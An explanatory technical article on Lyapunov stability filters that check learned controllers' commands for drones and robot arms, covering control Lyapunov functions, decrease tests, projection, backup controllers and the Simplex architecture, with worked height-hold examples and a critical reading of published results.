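# Lyapunov stability filters for learned controllers in flight and robotics

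## What a stability filter does and the control theory behind it

A Lyapunov stability filter is software that checks a controller's commands before they reach a machine's motors. Suppose a small drone is meant to hover at a height of ten metres, and a neural network chooses its commands. A gust lifts the drone to eleven metres. The network's training included few such gusts, and it responds with a command to climb. The filter uses the equations of motion to predict where the command would take the drone, and computes a number, V, that measures how far the drone is from a steady hover at ten metres. Climbing would make V grow, so the filter blocks the command or substitutes one that makes V fall. It checks the next command a few milliseconds later.

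V is a Lyapunov function. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that one can prove a system settles down without solving its equations of motion, by finding a quantity that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else and showing that it always falls. Engineers have long used such functions to design controllers. A stability filter uses one while the machine is running, to check commands from a source that nobody has proved sound. *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (Didier, Zanelli and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter of this kind for commands from a human driver or a learning algorithm, and tests it on a simulated car keeping its lane. *CALOS* (2026) describes one for quadrotors (drones with four rotors). This filter makes the smallest correction to a learned controller's torque commands that satisfies both a Lyapunov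 condition and a limit on tilt. Most published filters for learned controllers use a different test, usually with a barrier function, which keeps the machine among allowed states but need not bring it back to its goal.

### Why a good average does not bound a single command

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts the rule to increase the expected total reward.

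A recent example is RAPTOR, a flight controller small enough to run on the cheapest drone hardware. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes and motors, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher network for each. The reward fell with distance from the target and with abrupt changes in the motor commands, and a simulated drone that left the permitted range of positions and speeds lost 100 points. The researchers then trained one network of 2,084 parameters to reproduce the commands of all the teachers. This network keeps a short memory from step to step and uses it to infer what sort of drone it is flying.

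Eschmann and colleagues flew the network on ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining it. Tracking error on a ten-second figure-eight averaged 0.11 metres across the quadrotors, and one recovered after a blow from below tipped it past 90 degrees. *VLN on the Fly* (2026), which describes a drone that follows spoken-style instructions, uses the same network as its low-level controller, also without retraining.

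Both stages of the training optimise averages, however. The teachers maximise an expected sum of rewards, and the final network minimises the mean squared difference between its commands and theirs. Suppose the network issues a million commands, which takes nearly three hours at RAPTOR's training rate of 100 commands a second, and matches the teacher perfectly except for fifty in a row, each wrong by the motors' full range. On a scale where that range is 1, the mean squared error is only 0.00005. But fifty commands last half a second, and a drone whose motors stop for that long drops 1.2 metres and is then falling at almost 5 metres per second. A single bad command rarely matters at these rates, but a run of them is dangerous. Runs are most likely in states that training hardly covered, because there the same mistake recurs at every step.

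Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list the guarantees of reinforcement learning that builds no model of the machine as "none intrinsic". Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *LC-SAC*, note that algorithms that prioritize reward often produce controllers that may oscillate or let the state diverge. They add a Lyapunov penalty during training, which improves the controller on average but does not check any command in flight.

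RAPTOR showed a mild case. Some of the drones oscillated slowly in height, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They greatly reduced the oscillation by blending in accelerometer data. Their evidence that the controller is stable comes from flights and simulations, which is good evidence about the conditions they tried. The open-source autopilot PX4 now includes the network as an experimental module. PX4's *RAPTOR* documentation reports zero crashes in the developers' experiments, yet it recommends a spring-loaded switch for first flights. Releasing the switch returns the drone to an ordinary flight mode, so the pilot does the filter's job at human reaction speed.

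### State, action and feedback in a height-hold task

The control theory needed to replace the pilot with a calculation can be introduced with a drone that only has to hold its height. Let p be the height error in metres, positive when the drone is too high, and let v be its vertical speed in metres per second, positive upwards. The pair x = (p, v) is the *state*, the numbers that describe the machine at one moment. The state includes speed because a drone that is a metre too high and dropping fast needs a different command from one hovering at the same height.

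The *action* u is the commanded vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, after the flight software has added the thrust that cancels gravity. A *candidate action* is one that a controller has proposed and the actuators have not yet received. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the motion is

p′ = v,  v′ = u.

These two equations are the *model*, which predicts how the state changes under an action. Control engineers call this model a double integrator. It is simple, but *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses it for a quadrotor's movement through space, although that paper's filter runs a barrier test. RAPTOR would need a longer model because its actions are four motor commands. The equations would also have to cover how thrust grows with motor speed and how the motors lag behind their commands.

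*Feedback* means repeatedly computing the action from the current state. The rule u = −p − v is a feedback controller in which the first term pushes the drone towards its target height and the second slows it down. At p = 0 and v = 0 the rule gives u = 0, and the drone stays where it is. This state is the goal, and it is also an *equilibrium*, a state that the controlled machine does not leave unless something disturbs it.

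The drone starts motionless, one metre too high. Under u = −p − v, it comes down, overshoots by about 16 centimetres and settles. Without the braking term −v, under u = −p, it oscillates forever between one metre above the target and one metre below. If the speed term has the wrong sign, even with a small coefficient, as in u = −p + 0.1v, each cycle is about 37 per cent larger than the last, and after a minute the swings reach some 20 metres. All three rules issue the same command, u = −1, at the starting state and differ only afterwards.

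An equilibrium is *stable* if, for any distance we choose, the machine stays within that distance of it whenever it starts close enough. It is *asymptotically stable* if the machine also converges to it from every nearby state. The bobbing drone's equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a one-centimetre bob neither grows nor shrinks. Adding the brake makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable, but a brake with the wrong sign makes it unstable.

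### A quantity that keeps falling

Those outcomes come from solving the equations, which is easy for a double integrator, impractical for a damped pendulum, and far harder for a quadrotor with a neural network in the loop. Lyapunov's method works without a solution. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, states it for a system whose goal is at x = 0. The method requires a smooth function V with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state in some region around the goal. If V never rises along the system's motion in that region, the goal is stable. If V strictly falls everywhere except at the goal, the goal is asymptotically stable. If V′ ≤ −αV for some positive number α, then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), which gives a time scale for the return to the goal.

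For the height-hold drone, take

V = p² + pv + v².

The middle term is negative when the drone is moving towards its target, so it is not obvious that V stays positive. Completing the square settles the matter:

V = (p + v/2)² + ¾v².

Neither part can be negative. For both to be zero, v must be 0, and then p must be 0 too, so V is positive at every state except the goal.

Whether V falls depends on the controller. Under u = −p − v, differentiating V and substituting p′ = v and v′ = −p − v gives

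V′ = 2pv + v² + p(−p − v) + 2v(−p − v) = −p² − pv − v² = −V.

So V decays exactly as e^(−t), losing about 63 per cent of its value every second from any starting state. During the overshoot, the height error crosses zero and grows in the other direction, but V keeps falling because it depends on speed as well as position.

The term pv makes V better suited to an instant-by-instant filter than the plainer p² + v² would be. The rate of change of p² + v² is 2v(p + u), which is zero whenever v = 0, so when a drone hovers motionless at the wrong height, no action can make that function fall at that instant. Tedrake's pendulum has the same problem. Friction drains its energy except at the top of each swing, where the pendulum is momentarily still, so the proof that it comes to rest needs an extra argument about those moments.

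A falling V also confines the machine. The *sublevel set* of V at a value c contains all states where V is at or below c. For the drone, it is a filled ellipse in the plane of p and v, centred on the goal. The drone can leave the ellipse only if V rises above c, so a drone that starts inside stays inside if V never rises. A *forward invariant set* is a set that the controlled machine never leaves once inside. Every bounded sublevel set on which V never rises is forward invariant.

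V is always at least ¾p² and at least ¾v². A drone that starts motionless and one metre too high has V = 1, so as long as V does not rise, the drone will stay within 1.16 metres of its target height and never move faster than 1.16 metres per second.

The *region of attraction* is the set of all states from which the controlled machine returns to its goal. For the double integrator under u = −p − v, it is the whole plane, but for real machines it seldom includes every state. Tedrake gives the one-variable example x′ = −x + x³. With V = ½x², the rate of change is V′ = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for x between −1 and 1, except at the goal x = 0, and positive outside that range. The system therefore returns to zero if it starts at 0.9 and moves away from zero if it starts at 1.1. Here the Lyapunov argument finds the exact region of attraction. In general it finds only part of the region, because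 a poorly chosen V can fail to decrease at states from which the machine would recover.

### From the proof to the filter

The confinement argument depends only on V not rising, so it holds whether a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator chooses the actions. A filter can therefore check one network output at one state, which takes a few multiplications, and avoid the harder task of proving something about every output.

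In the earlier example, the drone is at eleven metres, with p = 1, v = 0 and V = 1. The network outputs u = +1. In the model, holding that action for a tenth of a second gives p = 1.005 and v = 0.1 and raises V to 1.12, so the filter blocks it. The opposite action, u = −1, would lower V to 0.90, so the filter would allow it.

The *decrease test* requires V to fall at a minimum rate, because V could fall at every step without the system returning to the goal. For example, if V starts at 1 and drops by 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, the drops add up to 0.5, so V always stays above 0.5.

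The signals run as follows:

```
 sensors and estimator ---> state x ---+---> learned controller
          ^                            |             |
          |                            |     candidate action u
          |                            v             v
          |                        +-----------------------+
          |                        |   stability filter    |
          |                        |   (model and V)       |
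          |                        +-----------------------+
          |                                    |
          |                             permitted action
          |                                    v
       machine <--------------------------- actuators
```

The stability argument still holds if the learned controller is wrong, but an error in any other component can let a harmful command through or stop a harmless one. The Lyapunov function V may fail its conditions at some states, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls finding a valid one for a complicated machine "hard work". The model may leave out a payload or the wind, and the actuators may deliver less thrust than the filter permitted. The filter's calculation can also fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control in robots and vehicles, includes in its requirements for any such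 filter a corrective action that the machine can carry out and a fallback for when the optimisation finds none.

Errors in the state estimate are a particular concern because the controller and the filter both rely on it. Suppose the drone is a metre too high and sinking at 1.5 metres per second, but a stale reading puts its speed at zero. The controller commands u = −1. The filter uses the same reading, predicts that V will drop from 1 to 0.90, and allows the command. V is actually 1.75, and it rises to 1.92 over the next tenth of a second.

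## Testing whether a proposed action lowers the Lyapunov function

A stability filter needs a function that some action can always lower. For the height-hold drone, V = p² + pv + v² meets this requirement, but p² + v² does not.

A *control Lyapunov function* is a smooth function V of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. At every state other than the goal, at least one action must make V decrease. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, which describes a machine with a controller already chosen, it depends only on the machine and its available actions. This suits a filter, because nobody can say in advance what a neural network will propose.

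Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, proved that a continuous feedback rule can stabilise a machine exactly when the machine has a smooth Lyapunov function of this kind. The theorem needs "relaxed" controls, which amount to switching between actions arbitrarily fast, unless the equations of motion are linear in the action, as they are for the height-hold drone and for a robot arm driven by torques at its joints. The existing proofs gave no practical way to compute the feedback rule. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied an explicit formula, which uses the same two quantities that a stability filter computes.

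### The continuous test

Write the machine's motion as

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The *drift* f(x) is how the state moves when the action is zero, and g(x) describes how the action changes that motion. For the drone, f = (v, 0) and g = (0, 1). Let ∇V be the gradient of V, the list of its slopes in each direction of the state space. By the chain rule,

V′ = ∇V·f(x) + ∇V·g(x)u = a(x) + b(x)·u,

where a = ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes under the drift alone, and b = ∇V·g measures how strongly each component of the action affects that rate. The decrease test at rate α is

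a(x) + b(x)·u ≤ −αV(x).

At any one state, a, b and V are fixed and only u can vary. The inequality is linear in u, so it divides the space of actions into two half-spaces, one where every action passes and one where every action fails. The border between them is a point with one actuator, a line with two, and a plane with three.

For the drone, ∇V = (2p + v, p + 2v), which gives a = 2pv + v² and b = p + 2v. With α = 0.5, when the drone is motionless and one metre too high, a = 0, b = 1 and V = 1, so the test is u ≤ −0.5. A command of −1 passes. A command of −0.2 also pushes the drone down, but it fails because it lowers V at a rate of only 0.2, and the test requires at least 0.5.

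Suppose every action that reaches the actuators passes, so that V′ + αV ≤ 0 at all times. The product V·e^(αt) changes at the rate e^(αt)(V′ + αV), which is never positive, so the product never exceeds its starting value V(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives

V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt).

If V starts at 1 and α = 0.5, V is at most 0.0067 after ten seconds. Since V is at least ¾p², the drone is then within 9.5 centimetres of its target height, whatever actions the network proposed.

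Sontag's formula for a single actuator, in the same notation, is

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b

where b is not zero, and u = 0 where it is. Substituting it into V′ = a + bu leaves V′ = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the goal. For the motionless drone it gives u = −1. The rule is continuous at the goal only if V has what Sontag calls the small control property, meaning that near the goal arbitrarily small actions are enough to make V fall. The formula contains no α, so it promises a fall but not a chosen rate. Sontag also thought control Lyapunov functions easier to find, as a rule, than the controllers themselves, because whoever proves that a controller stabilises a machine usually has to produce a Lyapunov function anyway.

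A filter uses V more loosely than Sontag did, because it lets the controller choose anything in the passing half-space. This freedom makes the method attractive for learned controllers. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) use it during training in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their cost at each moment is a multiple of V plus a penalty on any amount by which V′ + λV exceeds zero, where λ is the desired decay rate. They prove that a policy that minimises the total discounted cost returns the machine to its goal exponentially fast from nearby states, even though it may briefly fail the test and incur the penalty. They checked the bounds numerically on a double integrator and on a cart balancing a pole, and used the method to train a humanoid robot to walk. The theorem covers the exact optimum, which reinforcement learning only approximates, and nothing checks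 the individual commands after training.

### States where the action has no influence

Now suppose the drone is one metre too high and already sinking at half a metre per second, so that p = 1 and v = −0.5. Then b = p + 2v = 0, and u drops out of the test. The test reduces to a ≤ −αV, or −0.75 ≤ −0.375, which is true, so every action passes, including a command to accelerate upwards at 100 metres per second squared.

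The action changes the drone's speed directly and its height only through the speed. With the height error held at one metre, V = 1 + v + v², which is lowest at v = −0.5. The drone is sinking at exactly this speed, where the slope of the curve is zero, so a small change of speed in either direction leaves V unchanged to a first approximation. V falls because the drone is approaching its target.

These states form the line v = −p/2 through the goal. In general, b = 0 gives one equation per actuator. A machine usually has more state variables than actuators, so these equations hold on a surface of states, where the action has no immediate effect on V.

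On that surface, the drift alone must lower V. Sontag showed that V is a control Lyapunov function precisely when a is negative wherever b = 0, except at the goal. A filter with a set rate α needs the stronger condition a ≤ −αV at those states. Otherwise the machine can reach a state where every action fails the test. On the drone's line, a = −3v² and V = 3v², so a = −V and the condition holds for any α up to 1. If an engineer sets α = 1.5 to get a faster return, no action passes the test anywhere on the line except at the goal. A faster rate would need a different V, and for a complicated machine the largest workable α is rarely so easy to find.

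### The discrete test

Flight computers act at intervals, so many methods compare V at one sample with V at the next. If F(x, u) is the state that the model predicts after one interval, the test is

V(F(x, u)) ≤ (1 − λ)V(x),

with λ between 0 and 1. After k passing steps, V is at most (1 − λ)^k times its starting value. Kushwaha and Biron use a condition of this form in their training method, LC-SAC. To match a continuous rate α over an interval of length T, set λ = 1 − e^(−αT). For α = 0.5 and a tenth of a second, λ is 0.049, and V must drop to at most 95.1 per cent of its present value.

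For the motionless drone one metre too high, holding u for a tenth of a second gives

V = 1 + 0.11u + 0.0105u².

A command of −1 brings V to 0.90 and passes, and −0.2 brings it to 0.98 and fails, as in the continuous test. But the squared term also puts a lower limit on u, which the continuous test does not have. The passing commands run from about −10 to −0.46. A downward push harder than −10 would give the drone so much speed within one interval that V would end up too high.

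The two tests differ more at p = 1 and v = −0.5, where the discrete test permits only commands between about −1.9 and 1.8. An upward command of 10 passes the continuous test but would raise V from 0.75 to 1.75 by the next sample. The continuous test is correct at the instant the filter applies it, but a digital controller holds its command until the next sample. The behavior of V between samples requires a separate argument.

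Kushwaha and Biron (2026) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that discrete conditions suit reinforcement learning because a program can evaluate them on recorded transitions without computing derivatives. This helps in training, but a filter has to decide before the transition happens, so it still needs a model to predict the next state. The passing actions also usually no longer form a half-space, since V at the next state is seldom linear in u, and the filter may have to search numerically for one that passes.

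### The smallest correction

When a candidate action fails the continuous test, the filter can replace it with the nearest action that passes. Call the candidate w and let c = −a − αV, so that the test reads b·u ≤ c. Any correction to w splits into a part along b and a part at right angles to b. The part at right angles leaves b·u unchanged and only makes the correction longer, so the smallest correction has the form u = w − sb for some number s. It should go just as far as the border, where b·u = c. Substituting gives b·w − s‖b‖² = c, and therefore s = (b·w − c)/‖b‖². A candidate that already passes needs no correction, so the complete rule is

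u = w − [max(0, b·w − c)/‖b‖²] b.

This is the *projection* of w onto the passing half-space. Computing it takes a few multiplications and one division. If the network outputs a climb command of +1 for the motionless drone, the projection replaces it with −0.5, the closest command that passes.

With several actuators, the projection makes the largest changes to the commands that affect V most. Suppose the drone must also hold a sideways position that obeys the same equations, and the filter uses the sum of the two Lyapunov functions as V. The drone is motionless, one metre too high and two metres too far to the right, so V = 1 + 4 = 5, a = 0 and b = (1, 2). At α = 0.5 the test is b·u ≤ −2.5. The network proposes accelerating at 1 metre per second squared both upwards and to the right, so b·w = 3, which exceeds the limit by 5.5. Since ‖b‖² = 5, the projection subtracts 1.1 times b and sends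 (−0.1, −1.2). The drone accelerates slightly downwards and much more strongly to the left, because its sideways error contributes more to V.

*Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) applies the same projection to a robot arm's learned policy without retraining it. The policy outputs a force, which the software converts into a velocity for the gripper. Because the command is a velocity, the drift term disappears, and the test becomes ∇V·u ≤ −kV for a constant k. V is also a barrier function, so the test covers safety as well as stability.

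Few Lyapunov projection methods have been published. In their review, Kushwaha and Biron list three works in their class of Lyapunov projection and shielding methods for reinforcement learning, and warn that the set of passing actions may be empty or numerically fragile. Their own formulation adds a slack variable to the right-hand side of the test and penalizes its square. With unlimited slack, the calculation always has a solution. But whenever the slack is positive, the action may fail the original test, and the exponential bound no longer follows. The alternative is to switch to a backup controller.

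The fragility comes from the division by ‖b‖². When the drone with the excessive rate α = 1.5 is one metre too high and sinking at 0.499 metres per second, b is 0.002, and the test requires a downward acceleration of at least 188 metres per second squared, about 19 times gravity. If the drone sinks at 0.501 metres per second instead, b changes sign and the test requires about the same acceleration upwards. The drone can produce neither acceleration, and the speed difference of two millimetres per second that switches between them is well within the noise of most sensors. This does not happen at α = 0.5, because near the line the drift alone passes the test by a wide margin and only a very large candidate would need correcting.

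### A filter with a learned Lyapunov function

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) applied this projection to a learned controller for a robot arm and trained V together with the controller. They started from the Slotine–Li controller, a classical method that adjusts its estimates of the arm's masses as the arm moves. A neural network, called a *residual policy*, adds a torque of up to 10 newton-metres at each joint and is trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm soft actor-critic. A second network estimates forces that the equations leave out, such as friction, and the filter uses these estimates to compute a(x).

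A third network produces V. Its output is a triangular matrix L that depends on the state, and

V = xᵀ(LLᵀ + εI)x = ‖Lᵀx‖² + ε‖x‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This V is zero at x = 0 and positive elsewhere whatever the network's weights, so training cannot break the first half of the definition. Whether V can always fall is a separate matter. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that a passing torque exists at every state if and only if a ≤ −αV wherever b = 0. The proof takes two cases. If b is not zero, the passing half-space always contains something, provided that the motors can deliver any torque. If b is zero, the test contains no torque, and either every torque passes or none does.

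For an arm with two joints, the state has ten numbers (angles, speeds, the errors in each, and a combined error), and there are two torques. The states where torque has no influence on V therefore form a set of at least eight dimensions, and no choice of V can reduce that set to the goal alone. Because the network's form does not guarantee the drift condition on this set, the training program samples states where b is small and lowers α if the condition seems at risk of failing.

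Another difficulty with the exponential decay theorem is that its bound cannot hold indefinitely in the experiments, where the arm follows a sine wave. The state includes the joint angles as well as the tracking errors, so V is zero only when every angle is zero. If V kept decaying, the angles and errors would both go to zero, which is impossible while the target keeps moving. The results below therefore provide evidence about tracking but do not demonstrate the theorem.

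### How much the policy and the certificate each contributed

The simulated two-joint arm has links that are each one metre long with a mass of one kilogram. It carries payloads of up to 1.5 kilograms, under either ordinary friction or five times as much. A numerical error ended the training run after 75 five-second episodes, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini evaluated the best saved version, from episode 49. They then switched its components on and off at a payload of 0.4 kilograms. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error in radians, averaged over five random seeds, with the change from the classical controller in brackets.

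| Configuration | Ordinary friction | Fivefold friction |
|---|---|---|
| Classical controller alone | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| With the policy, no filter | 0.397 (−5%) | 0.327 (−18%) |
| With the policy and a filter using a hand-derived V | 0.397 (−5%) | 0.374 (−6%) |
| The same, with the friction network | 0.397 (−5%) | 0.327 (−18%) |
| With the policy, the friction network and a filter using the learned V | 0.247 (−41%) | 0.304 (−24%) |
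| The same, with a margin for model error | 0.443 (+6%) | 0.452 (+13%) |

The complete system cut the error by 41 per cent under ordinary friction and 24 per cent under heavy friction. Under ordinary friction, the policy alone accounts for about an eighth of the improvement, and the rest appears only when the learned V replaces the hand-derived one. Under heavy friction, the policy alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Cirrincione and Fagiolini call the learned V the dominant source of improvement, but that is true only under ordinary friction.

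A filter with the hand-derived V never improved on the unfiltered policy. Without the friction network, it raised the tracking error under heavy friction from 0.327 to 0.374 radians. Cirrincione and Fagiolini conclude that the friction network had no effect on tracking, but judging by those two errors, it seems to have had one when the filter used the hand-derived V.

The rows also don't fully separate the policy's effect from the filter's. They all come from one jointly trained system, so the "policy alone" is a policy that learned with a filter correcting it. No row combines the learned V with the classical controller and no policy, which would show what the filter can do by itself. A projection that improves tracking by more than a third is working as a second controller, changing torques in ways that happen to reduce the error. That is useful, but it is different from catching rare bad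 commands.

The gains were also limited to a few conditions. In a separate evaluation over eight payloads and both levels of friction, the complete system beat the classical controller in three of the sixteen. Two of these were at 0.4 kilograms, near the middle of its training range, where the improvements were even larger, at 53 and 48 per cent. (That evaluation followed the training schedule for α, which stopped at 0.5, while the component comparison fixed α at 1.) With payloads of 0.8 kilograms or more, the system's error was 23 to 39 per cent higher than the classical controller's. The paper's text also reports a 32 per cent gain at 0.2 kilograms under heavy friction, but its table shows more than double the classical controller's error there.

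With no payload and ordinary friction, the average error was 22 radians, or three and a half full turns. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this to states where b is close to zero, so that dividing by ‖b‖² turns small excesses into large torques. Switching the filter off whenever ‖b‖² fell below about 0.001 reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the policy probably also contributes. They write that the stability guarantees held throughout the evaluation, citing the absence of divergence at payloads of 0.4 kilograms and above. That claim is hard to reconcile with the arm losing its target when it carried no payload, a condition within the training range.

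On an idealised arm with no friction or payload, a separately trained system had an average error of 0.409 radians over ten seeds, 23 per cent lower than the classical controller's 0.531. The filter corrected about 9 per cent of the actions in training. This is some evidence that the gain at 0.4 kilograms was not due to chance in one training run, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the policy and how much from the filter.

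### The seven-joint arm and the warm-start failure

Cirrincione and Fagiolini also trained the system on a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint research arm, with payloads of up to five kilograms. The state grows to 35 numbers. The baseline controller used the exact masses and forces from the simulator, and its tracking error was 0.162 radians. After 40 episodes, the learned system's error was 0.165 radians, and the filter was correcting 36 per cent of the actions. Because the baseline's equations were perfect, a learned correction could improve almost nothing, so the experiment mainly shows that the calculations still work at this size. Training did not diverge, and the error varied by less than 2 per cent across payloads.

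The more useful finding came from continuing to train a partly trained system. Cirrincione and Fagiolini did this in nine variants, most of them with a different reward. All nine ended with errors between 0.178 and 0.186 radians, and the filter corrected about 70 per cent of the actions. Continuing with the reward that had worked when training from scratch gave almost the same result, with an error of 0.178 radians and 71 per cent of actions corrected.

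Their explanation is that V adapts to whichever policy generates its training data. Actions that depart from that policy then tend to fail the test, and the filter pushes them back, so the policy changes little even under a new reward. They advise retraining V from scratch whenever the task or the reward changes. The explanation is plausible, but the fresh start reset both the policy and V, and the comparison includes only one fresh run. Resetting V while keeping the old policy would test the explanation directly.

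## What happens after an action is rejected

When an action fails the test, a filter commonly does one of three things. It can project the action, try another candidate, or hand control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. The choice determines what engineers must prove beforehand and how much computing each step takes.

### Trying the next candidate

A controller can supply several candidate actions in order of preference, and the filter sends the first one that passes. When the height-hold drone is motionless and one metre too high, and the discrete test uses α = 0.5 with samples a tenth of a second apart, commands between about −10 and −0.46 pass. If the network outputs +1, −0.2 and −1, in that order, the filter sends −1.

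Checking each candidate takes one model prediction and one evaluation of V, so checking ten takes at most ten times as long as checking one. The method needs no derivatives or optimisation, so the model can be a simulator and the actions can be whole manoeuvres with no intermediate actions to project onto. Switching between candidates does not invalidate the stability argument, because every action that passes lowers the same V.

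However, every action on the list can fail the test. If the network had proposed +1, 0 and −0.2, the filter would have had nothing to send. Drawing more samples from the network may not help, because a network that wrongly proposes a climb will often propose other climbs too. A safer design ends the list with an action proved to pass at every state. For the drone, u = −p − v is such an action. From any state, it brings V to at most 91.1 per cent of its present value over a tenth of a second, and the test allows up to 95.1 per cent. Only this last action needs a proof, however many network outputs come before it. A library of stored controllers that share one Lyapunov function can work in the same way.

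### Correcting the action

The projection formula returns a command whenever b is not zero, but the motors may be unable to deliver it. Suppose a heavily loaded drone hovers four metres too low. At α = 0.5, it must accelerate upwards at no less than 2 metres per second squared to pass the continuous test, but its motors can produce only 1.5. No available command passes, although the drone could climb back more slowly. Anyone using projection must therefore prove that, at every state where the machine will operate, some action within the actuator limits passes the test.

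The formula is not enough when the actuators have limits or the action must pass several tests at once. The filter then usually solves a quadratic program, which finds the closest action that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that the problem becomes much harder when the equations of motion are not linear in the action. It is then difficult to guarantee that the solver will finish within the control period.

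They also warn of *chattering*. Near a boundary, small fluctuations in the state can turn a constraint on and off many times a second, and the rapid command changes wear out the actuators. Their warning is about barrier filters and applies only partly to the projection here. The projection's correction starts from zero at the border of the passing half-space, so crossing the border does not by itself make the command jump. Large jumps occur where b is close to zero, as they did for the drone whose required acceleration changed sign between two nearly equal speeds.

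### The Simplex architecture

Switching to a backup controller avoids having to search for an action that passes the filter. The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified with a simple, verified backup, and a decision module chooses between them. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described it as a way to install new control software while a machine runs, and demonstrated it on a system that deposits thin films on semiconductors. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose it for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

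Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the switching rule by comparing it to sorting. A program can quickly check whether a list is in order, so it can use a fast, unverified sorting routine and fall back on a slow, verified one when the check fails. There may be no way to check whether a control command is correct, but the decision module can predict the state that the command leads to and check whether the backup could still stabilise the machine from there. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives the others what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt".

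Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal controller is complex software that Boeing developed for this aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay in states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

Those states make up the backup's region of attraction. Engineers often approximate this region with a sublevel set of the backup's Lyapunov function that lies inside it, so the rule accepts a command if V ≤ c at the predicted state. This rule is looser than the decrease test. Suppose engineers have verified the drone's backup, u = −p − v, wherever V is at most 1. The drone hovers half a metre too high, with V = 0.25, and the network keeps commanding +1. The decrease test would reject the first of these commands. The Simplex rule accepts five, and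 the backup takes over only when a sixth would raise V from 0.95 to 1.23.

The learned controller can therefore use the whole region, but nothing makes it converge, so it could circle inside the region forever. Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha add a convergence guarantee to this kind of switching. Their method switches between a controller with a Lyapunov certificate and one without, using two adjustable thresholds. They prove that the combined system approaches its target set from every starting state.

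In Simplex, engineers do most of the work before the machine runs, when they establish the backup's region. Sha also requires that faults in the unverified controller cannot corrupt the backup or the switching code, and that the backup always runs on time. At run time, the decision module needs only a prediction and a comparison with c. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance and relies on checks during operation instead, which moves much of the computing to run time. The backup's region also depends on the machine's condition. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics so much that the original design no longer works.

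### Switching too late

The backup controller's guarantee covers only states inside its region of attraction, so the switch has to happen before the machine leaves that region. Suppose the motion under the backup follows the earlier example x′ = −x + x³, whose region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1. A learned controller is driving x upwards at 1 unit per second, and the decision module runs every tenth of a second.

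At x = 0.95, the state is still inside the region. A module that checks only the present state lets the learned controller continue, and at the next check x is 1.05. The backup takes over, but x³ now exceeds x, and in the model x grows without limit within 1.2 seconds. A module that predicts one step ahead calculates that 1.05 is outside the region, so it switches to the backup at 0.95, and x returns to zero. In practice, the module must predict as far ahead as the moment the backup's first command takes effect, allowing for computing time and actuator lag.

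A backup controller that eventually stabilises the machine may still correct its course too slowly to prevent harm. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup designs for setting no real-time deadline for this correction.

Switching to the backup very early would avoid these failures but sacrifice much of the learned controller's performance. A poor rule for returning control brings back chattering. If the drone's decision module switches to the backup at V = 1 and returns control to the network just below 1, the network can immediately push V back up and trigger another switch. Waiting until V has fallen to 0.2 keeps the backup in charge for about 1.6 seconds, since V decays as e^(−t) under u = −p − v.

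Some designs avoid an abrupt switch by sending a weighted average of the learned and backup controllers' commands, with more weight on the backup as danger grows. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands may cancel each other. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle straight ahead.

### Assembling the region while the robot drives

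A single fixed region must hold in the worst conditions the machine might meet, so it is small. Jäger and colleagues enlarge it for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. The state is the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. Whether a backup can recover from a given state also depends on how sharply the path bends ahead and in which direction.

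The two backups are settings of a standard path follower, which steers towards a point a short way along the path. One aims for 1 metre per second and the other for 1.5. The slower one recovers from somewhat more states. For each setting, a program first finds an ellipse of states within which the robot converges to perfect tracking whatever the path's curvature. This ellipse is a sublevel set of a quadratic Lyapunov function. The program then divides the possible states into cells and the curvatures into narrow bands. For each combination, it bounds every trajectory the backup could produce. It keeps a cell if they all stay within a metre of the path and enter the ellipse within 3.5 seconds. This took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop.

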